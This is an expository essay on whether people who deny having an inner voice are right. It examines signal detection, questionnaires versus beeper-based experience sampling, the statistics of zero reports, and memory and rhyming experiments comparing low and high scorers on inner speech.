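Everyone who says they have no inner voice is making a judgment of absence. Mazor, in *Inference about Absence as a Window into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that such judgments require knowledge about oneself that judgments of presence do not. He imagines a shopper looking for oat milk and a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. The shopper knows the oat milk is there because he sees it. He concludes that there are no durians because he smells none, but this works only if he would have smelled one, so he sniffs a mandarin to check that his nose is working.

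Mazor finds the same distinction in the work of the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, who gave two definitions of knowing *whether* something is true. Under the first, John knows whether it is past three o'clock if he knows it is when it is, and knows it isn't when it isn't. A clock gives him evidence either way. Under the second, John knows whether something is true if he would know it were true, and knows that he would. This definition fits questions such as whether he has ever met a certain person. His memory holds no record of *not* meeting her, so he relies on having no memory of her and on his belief that he would have remembered her face.

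Most people who deny having inner speech are inferring its absence from not having noticed any. That inference is only as good as their ability to notice inner speech when it occurs. Someone who has plenty of inner speech can judge that ability from experience, but someone who has never knowingly had any cannot.

A person can partly check whether they would notice inner speech by saying a word silently on purpose. If they notice the word, they have some reason to think they would also notice words that came without effort, though those may be fainter. If they notice nothing, they learn less, because they can't tell whether they failed to produce the word or failed to notice it.

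Laboratory experiments show the same difference between presence and absence. Volunteers look for a very faint pattern and say whether it was there. On average, they answer "no" more slowly and less confidently than "yes", even when they are right. Mazor explains that a clear glimpse of the pattern is enough to answer "yes", while a blank screen looks much like one with a pattern they missed.

This difference shrinks or even reverses when experimenters make the pattern hard to see by overloading people's attention rather than by dimming it. One suggestion is that people can tell when they were distracted, and so might have missed something, but cannot tell when a pattern was too dim for them to see. Priya might similarly realize that she was too busy with the traffic to be sure, and say so. Someone whose introspection always missed silent words would have no such warning, and could confidently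 but wrongly report having no inner voice.

People's beliefs about their own minds can affect what they report. In *Beliefs about perception shape perceptual inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press ran three experiments with barely visible patterns and concluded that people use such beliefs when they decide that nothing was there. According to *Distinguishing absence of awareness from awareness of absence* (2020), changes in attention, or in beliefs about attention, can alter whether people report being aware of something without altering how the brain represents it. By the same reasoning, a viral post could persuade someone that they would surely notice an inner voice if they had one, and so change their answer from "I'm not sure" to "no".

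People can judge that something is absent more easily when they know exactly what to expect. In Mazor's example, they quickly spot that J is missing when they see I followed by K. "Did you silently say 'milk' just now?" similarly tells people what to look for, whereas "Do you have an inner voice?" leaves them to work out what they should have noticed.

### Two people with equal sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can notice something from how readily they say they noticed it. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales extends the theory to people's judgments about their own experience.

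Suppose that at any moment a person has some inner evidence that they have just experienced silent words. The evidence varies even when there were no words, because a stray image or feeling can seem a little like speech. On the scale used here, the evidence at those wordless moments has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical variation around the average, of 1 unit. When the person did experience silent words, the evidence varies by the same amount around a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the person's *sensitivity*, which psychologists write as d′ and pronounce "d-prime".

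The person says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds some level, called their *criterion*. When an episode of inner speech did occur, "yes" is a *hit* and "no" is a *miss*. When there were no words, "yes" is a *false alarm* and "no" is a *correct rejection*.

Suppose Priya and Maya both have a d′ of 1.5, so their real episodes of inner speech produce evidence that averages 1.5. Maya's criterion is 0.5, one unit below that average. In a bell-shaped distribution, 84 percent of cases lie above that point, so she says "yes" to 84 percent of her real episodes. Priya's criterion is 2.5, one unit above the average, so she says "yes" to only 16 percent of hers. Maya's lower criterion also produces more false alarms: she says "yes" at about 31 percent of the moments when there were no words, compared with 0.6 percent for Priya.

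Suppose a beeper interrupts each sister 100 times, and each is experiencing inner speech at exactly 25 of those moments. Maya reports inner speech about 44 times, and about 21 of those reports are correct. Priya reports it about 4 times and is nearly always correct. With only 30 beeps, Priya would have about a one in four chance of never reporting inner speech, even though it occurred at seven or eight of them.

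In a vision experiment, a researcher could easily discover that the sisters are equally sensitive, because the researcher knows when the pattern was on the screen. Maya's hit rate of 84 percent corresponds to a point 1 standard deviation above the middle of the bell curve, and her false alarm rate of 31 percent to a point 0.5 below it. The difference, d′, is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5 for Maya and −1 − (−2.5) = 1.5 for Priya. With inner speech, nobody else knows when it occurred. The researcher sees only that Maya said "yes" 44 times and Priya 4 times, and would naturally conclude that Maya has far more inner speech.

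Knowledge and expectations can shift a person's criterion for reporting an experience. Morales describes a person who takes strong painkillers for a toothache and an hour later, with the pain now mild, judges that it has gone. If they knew that painkillers usually take several hours to remove such pain completely, they would more readily report the same faint ache. A frightened patient under a strong local anesthetic may yelp before the dentist has touched them, because they are ready to take almost anything for pain. A person who believes that everyone has an inner voice may need less evidence to report one than a person who has just read that many people have none.

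But a strict criterion can hide only inner speech that is faint or hard to recognize. If Priya's silent sentences were clear enough to give her a d′ of 4, she would report 93 percent of them even with her criterion of 2.5. So a strict criterion is a poor explanation for someone who has full sentences in their head every day and denies it. It explains missed fragments and condensed inner speech much better. Morales uses the theory's concepts without insisting on its exact mathematics, and nobody has measured d′ for spontaneous inner speech, so the sisters' numbers are only an example of what is possible.

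Someone who applied a strict criterion to all inner experience would also deny having most of their images and feelings. Nedergaard and Lupyan concede that a general difference in introspection might explain their results, but they reply that reports of inner speech and visual imagery, though related, do not always match. This is evidence against general strictness, although a person could still be strict about words alone.

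### Unconscious speech or unnoticed experience

Tom and Priya both report no inner voice. A test that detects the silent speech process would find it in both of them, but it would not show which of them had experienced words. Mckilliam notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that errors like Priya's are widely thought to be difficult or even impossible to detect, and that some researchers have therefore given up on introspection.

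Morin proposes recording the spontaneous brain activity of people who say they have no inner speech, focusing on the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is reliably active when people talk to themselves silently. He says activity there would challenge the existence of anendophasia. It would suggest that these people are not like Nora. But Tom would also show the activity, and he has anendophasia as Nedergaard and Lupyan define it.

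Some philosophers would deny that there is any difference between Tom and a Priya who never notices her words. Sydney Shoemaker thought it was nonsense to say that a person could be in extreme pain and unaware of it. He held that a rational person who is in a mental state will, given certain background conditions, believe that they are in it. Morales replies that a very weak pain is much easier to miss than an extreme one. He also cites patients with damage to the front of the brain who could see a pattern as well as anyone, but were only half as good at judging when they had seen it correctly. This shows that a person's judgment of their own perception can fail while the perception works. But the patients were rating their confidence in an answer, so the result doesn't quite show that they misjudged an experience, though Morales argues that the two kinds of judgment go together in practice.

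Researchers can separate some versions of Priya's case from Tom's. If she forgets her silent words within a minute, a beep that interrupts them should help. If she thinks of them as something else, an interviewer can avoid the word "voice" and ask her to describe what she experienced. A person who says they pictured the words "milk, rice, soap" in that order has reported language, whatever they call it, while Tom would have no such experience to describe. Even this could mislead, since Dorothy preferred one wording to another without experiencing any words.

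If Priya begins to report silent words after a week of beeps and interviews, she may not have been experiencing them all along. The interviews might have led her to expect them, or attending closely to her thoughts might have turned an unconscious process into an experience. Morales accepts that introspection can make an experience stronger, and that people cannot know exactly what an experience is like when they are not attending to it. Tom might also begin to report silent words after a week of training, even if his earlier denials were correct.

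## Questionnaires and experience sampling

A person who says they have no inner voice is summarizing years of experience. Psychologists can collect such summaries more carefully with questionnaires, or they can use experience sampling, which means asking people what was in their minds at a particular moment. The two methods give very different figures for how much inner speech people have, and the psychologists who use them disagree about whether one method is wrong or the two measure different things.

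### Questionnaires

McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough published the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire in 2011. Respondents rate 18 statements about their inner speech from 1 ("Certainly does not apply to me") to 6 ("Certainly applies to me"). The statements cover four features: whether inner speech resembles a back-and-forth conversation, whether people use it to judge or encourage themselves, whether it includes other people's voices, and whether it is shortened compared with talking aloud. In the first study, 75 to 80 percent of respondents reported conversational and self-judging inner speech, and a substantial minority reported the other two.

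*Relations among questionnaire and experience sampling measures of inner speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) reports that the questionnaire is reliable in two senses. People who agree with one statement about a feature tend to agree with the others about it (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, is above 0.8). People who take the questionnaire twice also get fairly similar scores, with correlations above 0.6. Those who report other people's voices or a lot of self-judgment in their inner speech tend to report more anxiety, and the latter also tend to report lower self-esteem.

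But respondents rate what their inner speech is like when it happens, not how often it happens. Nora, the imaginary shopper who produces no silent speech, should choose 1 for all 18 statements. So should someone who silently narrates their whole day in complete sentences and in their own voice, but never argues with themselves or judges what they do. The lowest possible score therefore doesn't identify people without inner speech.

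Nedergaard and Lupyan chose their high and low groups with the Internal Representations Questionnaire, which Lupyan had developed earlier with Hettie Roebuck. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about thinking in words, picturing things, seeing written words in the mind and manipulating mental images. One of the verbal statements is about thinking through problems as a conversation with oneself. The score is the average rating, so a low score means that a person mostly disagreed with such statements. Fernyhough could therefore object that the low group did not lack inner speech.

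Other questionnaires are more directly about frequency. In the Self-Talk Scale, people rate from "never" to "very often" how much they talk to themselves in 16 kinds of situation. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, including Hurlburt, 2019) presents the Nevada Inner Experience Questionnaire, which has only two items on inner speech. People answer each by marking a point on a line. The first item is "How frequently do you talk to yourself in your inner voice?", with a line from "Never" to "Always". The second is what portion of their inner experience is in inner speech, with a line from "None" to "All". The score is the average of the two marks, from 0 to 100.

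These instruments don't agree with each other very well. In 2011 Bob Uttl, Morin and another colleague gave students several questionnaires on self-talk. Each was internally consistent, but only two correlated more than weakly with each other. The scores also had little relation to what the same students had written when asked to list the things they say to themselves. Internal consistency is poor evidence that the answers are right, because someone with a fixed but mistaken idea of their own mind can answer similar questions consistently.

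Hinwar and Lambert used a questionnaire on imagined sounds of all kinds in their survey of anauralia. The 128 participants answered its 14 items on how vividly they could imagine sounds, and another 16 on how vividly they could picture things. The two sets of scores were closely correlated, at 0.83. Of the 34 people whose visual scores indicated aphantasia, 28 also met the criterion for anauralia, five reported weak auditory imagery and one reported average auditory imagery. Twenty-four people chose the lowest answer on all 30 items.

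Someone who gives the same answer thirty times may be sincere, or may be clicking without reading. Hinwar and Lambert point out that the questions about sound came first, before people could have got into the habit of clicking the same option. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't rule out carelessness from the start. A more serious worry is that people with a strict standard for calling anything an image would score low on both questionnaires even if they had both kinds of imagery, which could produce part of the correlation.

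Recruiting through aphantasia groups probably raised the correlation too, because it added many people at the bottom of both scales. An earlier study of 76 college students, none of whom had aphantasia by the same criterion, found a correlation of 0.62. Other surveys also suggest a looser link. In one, nearly three quarters of 267 people with aphantasia reported some imagery in senses other than vision, though it was weak on average.

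The survey provides only limited evidence about inner speech in any case, because its questions were about hearing sounds in the mind, not speaking silently.

### How descriptive experience sampling works

Hurlburt's beeper method, descriptive experience sampling (DES), is meant to capture what he calls pristine experience, meaning everyday experience that the researcher has not disturbed. *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* describes the procedure. The volunteer makes an appointment for an interview, then chooses about three hours during the preceding day to wear the beeper. It sounds about six times, at random, while the volunteer goes about their usual activities. At each beep, they try to catch what they were experiencing in the last second or two before it and write it down.

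The interview takes place within 24 hours, while the volunteer can still use the notes to recall the moments. For each beep, the interviewers first ask what, "if anything", the volunteer was experiencing when it sounded, which allows the volunteer to answer "nothing". They don't mention words, pictures or feelings in this question, because a volunteer who hears those categories may feel obliged to report something for each. They then ask for detail and try to establish what the volunteer means by the words they use. One interviewer writes a description of each moment and circulates it to the others for correction. At the end, the team reviews all the descriptions and then sorts them into categories such as inner speech and feelings.

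The volunteer repeats this on 4 to 10 days, depending on the study. The DES interviews also train the volunteer. Researchers using other sampling methods usually give their instructions once, but Hurlburt thinks hardly anyone can follow them until they have tried and discussed the result. On the first day, a volunteer may say "I was startled by the beep", which describes what happened after the moment in question. Another may say "I was feeling grumpy all day", which describes many hours before it, or "I always talk to myself", which is a belief and doesn't describe any moment. The interviewers explain each time how such statements differ from a description of the moment, and throw out the first day's reports.

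The same training changes how people use the phrase "I was saying to myself". Hurlburt gives the example "I was saying to myself that that phone case is really cool." He thinks such an experience would often be better described as feeling drawn to the sparkly blueness of the case, without any words. The phrase is misleading partly because its grammar doesn't require exact words. Someone who says "I told him that I was tired" gives the gist and may have used quite different words. "I told myself that it would be fine" is looser still, since English speakers use it for nearly any kind of reassuring thought. The volunteer has used an ordinary expression for thinking, which is not exactly a mistake, but the researcher takes it as a claim about speech until a request for the exact words suggests that there were none.

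*Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* cites an earlier DES study in which volunteers reported inner speech at 26 percent of beeps, with individuals ranging from 0 to 75 percent. In an older beeper study without interviews, college students filled in a short questionnaire after each beep and reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time, according to Alderson-Day and Fernyhough's review. Both studies sampled random moments, so some of the difference must come from the questionnaire and the lack of training.

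### Comparing questionnaires with sampled moments

Alderson-Day and Fernyhough tested their own questionnaire against a phone app. Fifty-one university students filled in the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire and then used the app for two weeks. Twice a day, at random times, it prompted them to rate four statements about that moment, such as "I was having a back and forth conversation in my head". On average they answered 63 percent of the alerts.

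The students rated all four features lower for particular moments than in general. On the six-point scale, the average rating for self-judging inner speech fell from about 4.9 to 3.0, and for conversational inner speech from 4.4 to 3.2. As Alderson-Day and Fernyhough acknowledge, some drop was inevitable, because the students may have had no inner speech at many of the alerts.

The correlations between students' general descriptions and their reports at the alerts are harder to explain away. Students who generally described their inner speech as shortened also tended to do so at the alerts (a correlation of 0.69). Those who generally described it as self-judging were about as likely as others to report judging themselves at the alerts (0.03). Alderson-Day and Fernyhough suggest that people overestimate how often they scold themselves because they remember the times that were unpleasant or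 important. The alerts used only one statement for each feature, so the comparison is rougher than it looks.

Hurlburt, Heavey and their colleagues compared questionnaires with DES in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (2022). The same people put inner speech at about 70 percent on the questionnaires but reported it at fewer than 20 percent of beeps. The researchers concluded that the two sets of figures could not be reconciled and that questionnaires inflate the frequency of inner speech. The correlation between people's questionnaire scores and how often they reported inner speech at the beeps was also close to zero.

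Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, object that questionnaires and experience sampling measure different things. The Self-Talk Scale, a questionnaire Brinthaupt created, asks how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, such as when they have done badly. It does not measure how much of the day they spend talking to themselves. Similarly, people carry an umbrella on a larger share of rainy days than of all days.

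The objection works for that scale but is much less convincing for the Nevada questionnaire. Someone who marks a point well toward "All" when asked what portion of their inner experience is in inner speech does seem to be claiming something about how much inner speech they have. Brinthaupt and colleagues reply that people don't treat the question as being about proportions. The average "portions" for five kinds of experience ranged from 35 to 69 percent, which adds up to far more than 100. This is suggestive, but people can speak silently and feel annoyed at the same time, so the true portions need not add up to 100 either.

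They also argue that DES must underestimate self-talk, since people talk to themselves in response to particular events, which a random beep will usually miss. This seems mistaken, because random beeps catch stressful or difficult moments in proportion to how often they occur, and so give a fair estimate of the share of waking life that contains inner speech. But they are poorly suited to finding out what someone does in a rare situation. That limit could be important for a person who denies having inner speech, because their few silent words might come only when they need to keep a phone number in mind.

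They also criticize the open question at the start of the DES interview. Uttl and Kisinger showed people videos of car accidents and asked them to recall everything they could. Hardly anyone mentioned that the road was dry, but when asked directly whether it had been wet or dry, people almost always answered correctly. A DES volunteer might similarly leave out a few silent words that seemed irrelevant, although interviewers do ask follow-up questions about each moment. Brinthaupt and colleagues add that the samples were very small. With 12 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between −0.57 and 0.57. Such small samples weaken the claim that questionnaire scores and beep reports are unrelated, but they can hardly explain a gap between 70 and under 20 percent.

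### The experience of reading

The results of the two approaches differ most for silent reading. In the largest of three experiments that Moore and Schwitzgebel published in 2018, 1,233 people read a passage of about 500 words on their own computers. The passage was a rhyming poem, a dialogue or a description rich in visual detail. Between 30 and 90 seconds in, a beep sounded and a page of questions about the "final split second before the beep" replaced the passage. Readers answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe / Don't Know", and 59 percent said they had been experiencing inner speech.

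Brouwers, Heavey and colleagues (2018), in *Pristine Inner Experience*, used DES instead. They gave 260 people a questionnaire on self-talk and drew 16 at random from the top and bottom quarters, so the group was unlikely to be unusually quiet. The 16 students sampled their everyday experience for four days, with an interview of about an hour for each day. They then read complete short stories by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway. By Hurlburt's count, each student got eight beeps while reading, the first on the 24th page. In about 3 percent of these samples, or three or four in total, a student was silently speaking the text.

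Hurlburt compares the 59 percent with the 3 percent and calls the discrepancy shockingly huge. Part of it comes from what the two teams counted, since the 3 percent covers only silent narration of the story. Brouwers and colleagues found that students experienced words of some kind in about a quarter of the samples, including times when a particular word in the text stood out, when they silently commented on the story, and when the words had nothing to do with it. Moore and Schwitzgebel's readers could have answered "Yes" in some of these cases, because the question was about inner speech in general. If all the samples with words counted, the gap would shrink from about twentyfold to a little over twofold. The right figure for comparison is between 3 percent and a quarter, because noticing a printed word is different from saying it silently.

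Hurlburt attributes the rest to over-reporting by untrained readers. They had to read the question on the screen before answering it, and he thinks they probably read it in an inner voice. If so, they would have had a fresh example in mind when deciding whether they had just been speaking silently. They had also been reading for a minute or so, probably wondering what the experiment was about, and had no practice in telling one moment from the next.

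Moore and Schwitzgebel say that they do not necessarily reject this possibility, but some of their results count against a simple version of it. In their first experiment, they told one group of readers that many people hear inner speech when they read, and asked them to focus on it while reading a poem. This group did not report detectably more inner speech than groups who had focused on other things, so a suggestion evidently does not easily change such reports, at least within a minute or two. Readers also reported inner speech more often for dialogue than for visual description, as one would expect if they were describing something real. Neither result rules out the influence of beliefs readers already held, such as the belief that everyone reads with an inner voice.

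### Whether the reports predicted memory

If people who report inner speech while reading really hear or speak the words, they might remember the sound of a text better. Moore and Schwitzgebel tested this in each experiment. In the first, people read a poem and then picked out ten rhyming pairs from a list of twenty. Those who reported more inner speech did not do detectably better (the correlation was 0.11, which could easily be chance with 228 people).

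In the large experiment, each poem contained an invented word whose pronunciation readers could work out only from the rhyme. In one, the ship's name "Tenaisse" had to rhyme with "precise". Afterwards readers chose which of four words it rhymed with: "vice", "ace", "lacy" or "spicy". The correlation between inner speech reports and correct answers was 0.04 for reports about the passage as a whole and 0.08 for reports about the moment of the beep. Neither was statistically significant.

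The third experiment tested memory for similar-sounding words. People remember a list such as "mad, man, map" less well than "pen, rig, day", because they confuse similar sounds when they hold the words in mind by sound. If readers with more inner speech rely more on sound, the similar list should be harder for them to remember. The 547 participants showed no sign of this (correlations of −0.03 and −0.01), although the experiment was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12.

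The reports were quite consistent. People's general estimates of their inner speech at the start and end of the third experiment had a correlation of 0.87, but people gave them less than 15 minutes apart and may have remembered their first answers. General estimates also correlated with what people reported at the beep (0.55 to 0.57). However, the reports had almost no relation to how people handled the sounds of words.

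Moore and Schwitzgebel remain neutral on whether the reports were wrong or the experiences have little effect on memory. The second possibility is more plausible than it first sounds. As they note in their introduction, research on reading shows that the sound of words is important in how the mind takes in text, and this processing can be unconscious, like most of the eye movements in reading. If nearly everyone stores words by sound, whether or not they experience a voice, a test of sound-based memory would not separate those who hear the voice from those who don't. Tom, whose brain keeps the words of his shopping list active without his knowing, would score like anyone else.

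### Whether training removes mistakes or real inner speech

The drop in inner speech reports during DES training may not be due only to people correcting their mistakes. In *More than one voice* (2014), Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, who both have some experience with DES, argue that it can miss real inner speech. They concede that their questionnaire may overestimate inner speech, but give several reasons why DES might underestimate it.

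Alderson-Day and Fernyhough think the standard for counting a sample as inner speech is too strict. A volunteer must report both that there were words and what they were, but people forget exact wording much more easily than meaning. By the time someone starts writing, they may remember only the gist, and an interviewer might then class a real silent sentence as wordless. The beep can also interrupt a silent conversation, so that the sample includes only one of the voices. And volunteers share the common assumption that inner speech sounds like ordinary speech, so they may never think to mention the shortened kind. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough would tell volunteers beforehand that inner speech comes in several forms, while being careful not to suggest any.

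When a thought keeps some trace of speech, such as the rhythm of a sentence with a word missing, it should count as inner speech, though a DES interviewer could easily overlook it. But Alderson-Day and Fernyhough argue that the most condensed inner speech has no experienced features of language, and that nobody could tell it from what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. A volunteer who reports no words at such a moment has described their experience correctly. DES was never meant to determine whether the underlying process was a form of speech.

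The forgetting argument is the strongest of the group, but DES volunteers write their notes within moments of the beep, and some still report inner speech at up to three quarters of their beeps after training. The method evidently does not make inner speech impossible to report, though nobody knows how many sentences volunteers forget before writing their notes. Moore and Schwitzgebel also object that expert interviewers who follow no script are hard for others to copy, which hinders the independent replication that Hurlburt would like.

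Questionnaires probably overstate inner speech, while DES probably understates it. Most sources of error in questionnaires lead people to claim inner speech they did not have, so a firm denial goes against the general tendency. The main exception is people who, like Karl, take "voice" to mean an actual sound. Errors in DES tend to remove inner speech from reports, so they could explain why a volunteer reports none at all. A denial is therefore more credible when the person gives it in both settings than when it appears only in trained interviews.

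### What zero reports can show

Suppose a volunteer completes the training and never reports inner speech. How rare must it be in that person's life? Let *p* be the share of waking moments at which they experience it. The chance that one random beep misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* beeps miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run of misses becomes unlikely. Statisticians usually take the largest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time, and treat it as an upper limit. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

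*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of 24 beeps, six a day for four days, catches inner speech, the upper limit on how often it occurs is about 12 percent of waking time, or nearly two hours in a 16-hour waking day. A person who talked to themselves silently for that long each day would still have a one in twenty chance that no beep caught them doing it.

| Beeps, none with inner speech | Upper limit on the share of waking moments | Time per 16-hour day |
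|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 6.3 hours |
| 12 | 22% | 3.5 hours |
| 24 | 12% | 1.9 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 47 minutes |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 minutes |

The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of beeps, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 50 days of sampling. No practical amount of sampling would be enough for someone like Ines, who silently repeats a phone number a few times a month. If she does it three times a month for ten seconds each, researchers would need about 170,000 beeps to have a 95 percent chance of catching her doing it at least once.

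The calculation assumes that the volunteer notices and reports inner speech whenever a beep coincides with it. If they report only 16 percent of their episodes, like the imaginary Priya with her strict criterion, the 12 percent limit from 24 empty beeps applies only to the episodes they would report. The limit on all their inner speech is 12 divided by 0.16, or about 75 percent of moments. The calculation also assumes that the beeps are independent and fall at random over the whole waking day. In practice, six beeps come within about three hours, during which the person may be doing one thing.

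Ordinary people can also score zero by chance. Someone who experiences inner speech at 26 percent of moments, the DES average, has about a 3 percent chance of reporting none at 12 beeps. In a group of 30 such people, at least one would more likely than not score zero. The volunteers at the bottom of the 0 to 75 percent range in Hurlburt's work may therefore have had inner speech, and may not even have been unusual.

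In his 2026 commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, Hurlburt distinguishes people who are completely anendophasic, and never experience inner speech, from people who are mostly anendophasic, and experience it rarely. He says it may be impossible to tell them apart in practice, but he thinks that anendophasic people, or at least mostly anendophasic ones, exist and are probably common. Lind had argued that nobody had shown that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a run of samples without inner speech can support only the claim that a person is mostly anendophasic. It is less clear how common such people are, because in short studies chance alone would produce some participants with no inner speech in any sample.

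Better questionnaires also do not impress Hurlburt, because he wants fidelity, meaning descriptions that match the experience. He says Nedergaard and Lupyan treated anendophasia as a construct, a quantity that researchers define by a score, and so tested its validity. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015) argue in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience* that questionnaires can be valid and useful without describing experience faithfully. The self-judging part of the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire may be an example. People who score high on it report more anxiety, but the scores had no relation to what students reported when the app prompted them.

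DES descriptions, by contrast, may well be faithful, but Brinthaupt and colleagues know of no one who has used them to predict how people behave. A successful prediction would not prove that the descriptions are faithful, but it would give outsiders a reason to believe volunteers who report no words without having to trust the interviewers.

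## Memory and rhyming tests in people who report little inner speech

Researchers can test self-reports of inner speech without settling what anyone experienced, by checking whether the reports predict performance on tasks that silent speech should help with. Moore and Schwitzgebel tried this with readers and found almost no relation. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared people from opposite ends of a questionnaire and found that those who reported little inner speech did worse on two of four tests. What this result implies about silent speech depends on how silent speech supports memory.

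### How silent speech supports memory

The phonological loop is the part of working memory that holds words ("phonological" means to do with the sounds of language). In Baddeley's model, it consists of a store that briefly holds the sounds of words, and silent repetition that refreshes them. Heard words enter the store directly, but written words enter only if the person first says them silently.

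The best-known sign of this process is the phonological similarity effect, the trouble with similar-sounding words that Moore and Schwitzgebel looked for in readers. It also occurs with letters: people recall "B, G, D" in order less well than "B, Q, F". These letters don't look much alike, so someone who remembered only their shapes shouldn't find "B, G, D" especially hard to recall. The usual explanation is that the stored sounds are easy to confuse. According to the critical review *The phonological store of working memory*, Baddeley's framework at first attributed the effect to articulation instead. On either explanation, someone who shows the effect with a written list must have turned the letters into some form of silent speech.

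Articulatory suppression is the standard way to block that process. The person repeats an irrelevant word or syllable aloud, such as "the", while doing another task, which keeps the speech system too busy to say anything else silently. According to *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026), suppression typically removes the phonological similarity effect when people read the list, but often not when they hear it. This difference was one of the main reasons for proposing a store separate from articulation. Suppression also seems to affect words more than images. *Load effect of visual working memory on distractor interference* describes a study by Alloway and colleagues in which repeating a single number and counting each impaired memory for numbers but not for visual material.

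Someone who never produces silent speech should therefore perform unusually on these tests. Nora, the imaginary shopper with no silent speech, should find similar-sounding written words no harder to remember than others, and repeating "the" should impair her only as much as any other distraction would. Tom, who produces silent speech normally but never experiences it, should perform like everyone else.

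### Nedergaard and Lupyan's four tests

Nedergaard and Lupyan had already given the Internal Representations Questionnaire to 1,037 students and online workers for unrelated studies. They invited back people who averaged 3.5 or less, or 4.25 or more, on the items about thinking in words. After they excluded ten people for problems such as random answers, 46 low scorers and 47 high scorers remained. The middle of the five-point scale is 3, so a low scorer could still agree slightly, on average, that they think in words.

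The groups were similar in age, gender, education and dyslexia. Four people in the low inner speech group were not native English speakers, while everyone in the high group was. This difference could easily be due to chance, but it may have slightly lowered the low group's scores on tests that depend on English sounds and spelling.

In the memory test, participants saw five written words one at a time and typed them in order. They did this 24 times, with words from three sets that Baddeley devised in 1966. The words in one set sound alike but are spelled differently (bought, sort, taut, caught, wart). Those in another look alike but sound different (rough, cough, through, dough, bough). The control words neither sound nor look alike (plea, friend, sleigh, row, board). Each set appeared eight times, in a new order each time, so participants soon knew the words, and the main difficulty was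 remembering the order. Baddeley is British, and in many British accents all five words in the similar-sounding set rhyme. For most Americans, "sort" and "wart" rhyme only with each other, which may have weakened the effect of similar sounds among these participants, who were recruited largely in the United States.

People who scored higher on the questionnaire recalled more words in the right position, with 0.27 more words for each additional point (p = .011, so chance alone would produce a relation this strong in about 1 in 90 studies). The relation held when Nedergaard and Lupyan counted words recalled in any order (0.19 more words per point, p = .012).

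In the rhyming test, participants saw two pictures and had five seconds to decide whether their names rhymed. To do this without speaking, a person has to find both names and keep them in mind long enough to compare their sounds. Some pairs rhymed and had similar spellings, like "sock" and "clock", some rhymed despite different spellings, like "drawer" and "door", and some did not rhyme. Nedergaard and Lupyan dropped five pairs that participants got wrong at least half the time, probably because people had other names for the pictures. (Someone who calls a cab a taxi will not think it rhymes with "crab".)

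Each additional point on the questionnaire was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a correct answer (b = 0.34 in log-odds, p = .005). Low scorers were also roughly a tenth of a second slower, but Nedergaard and Lupyan found no reliable relation between score and speed (p = .42). If low scorers had judged rhymes by picturing the spellings, they should have fallen furthest behind on pairs like "drawer" and "door", whose endings are spelled differently. But they were 6 percentage points behind on those pairs and 7.5 points behind on pairs like "sock" and "clock".

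| Test | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in position, out of 5: control set | 3.69 | 4.19 |
| Words recalled: similar spelling | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Words recalled: similar sound | 3.02 | 3.43 |
| Rhymes judged correctly: similar spelling | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Rhymes judged correctly: different spelling | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Non-rhymes judged correctly | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| Arithmetic correct when switching without a cue | 93.2% | 94.6% |
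| Same/different judgments correct | 95.5% | 95.6% |

The other two tests showed no difference. In the task-switching test, people added 3 to a number or subtracted 3 from it. In some blocks they alternated between adding and subtracting, and had either a color cue, a plus or minus sign, or nothing to tell them which came next. In earlier experiments, articulatory suppression made switching harder when people had no cue, which suggests that they were silently reminding themselves what to do. If so, low scorers should have struggled most without a cue, but they were about as fast and accurate as high scorers in every condition.

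The same/different test used black silhouettes of three cats and three dogs. People take longer to judge that two different cats are different pictures than to judge that a cat and a dog are. Lupyan and others have suggested that this delay arises partly because the word "cat" makes the two cats seem more alike. In this study, people took an average of 923 milliseconds to answer "different" for two animals of the same kind and 843 for a cat and a dog. The delay was the same whatever people reported about their inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan conclude that either the delay does not come from language, or the test is too quick for inner speech to contribute much.

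The researchers suspect that low scorers had found other methods for task switching. According to the University of Copenhagen (2024), where Nedergaard works, some participants said they tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other. Tapping can help someone keep track of whether to add or subtract, which is all the task requires, but it could not help them keep track of the order of five words.

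If the low scorers had been careless or had not cared about the study, they would probably have done worse on every test, but they did worse on only two. This evidence is limited, because nearly everyone got more than 90 percent of the arithmetic and the silhouettes right, which left little room for carelessness to show. The low scorers may also have been weaker at language generally, since both tests on which they did worse depend on it. Nedergaard and Lupyan matched the groups on education but did not test vocabulary or reading skill.

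Nedergaard and Lupyan also examined whether performance on one task correlated with performance on another. Among low scorers, people who recalled more words also tended to judge more of the differently spelled rhymes correctly (a correlation of 0.48). Among high scorers, the correlations between recall, rhyming and uncued switching were weaker, between 0.16 and 0.30. They take this as a sign that low scorers use one common mechanism for several tasks. With fewer than 50 people in each group, correlations of 0.48 and 0.30 could easily differ by chance.

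### Talking aloud and similar-sounding words

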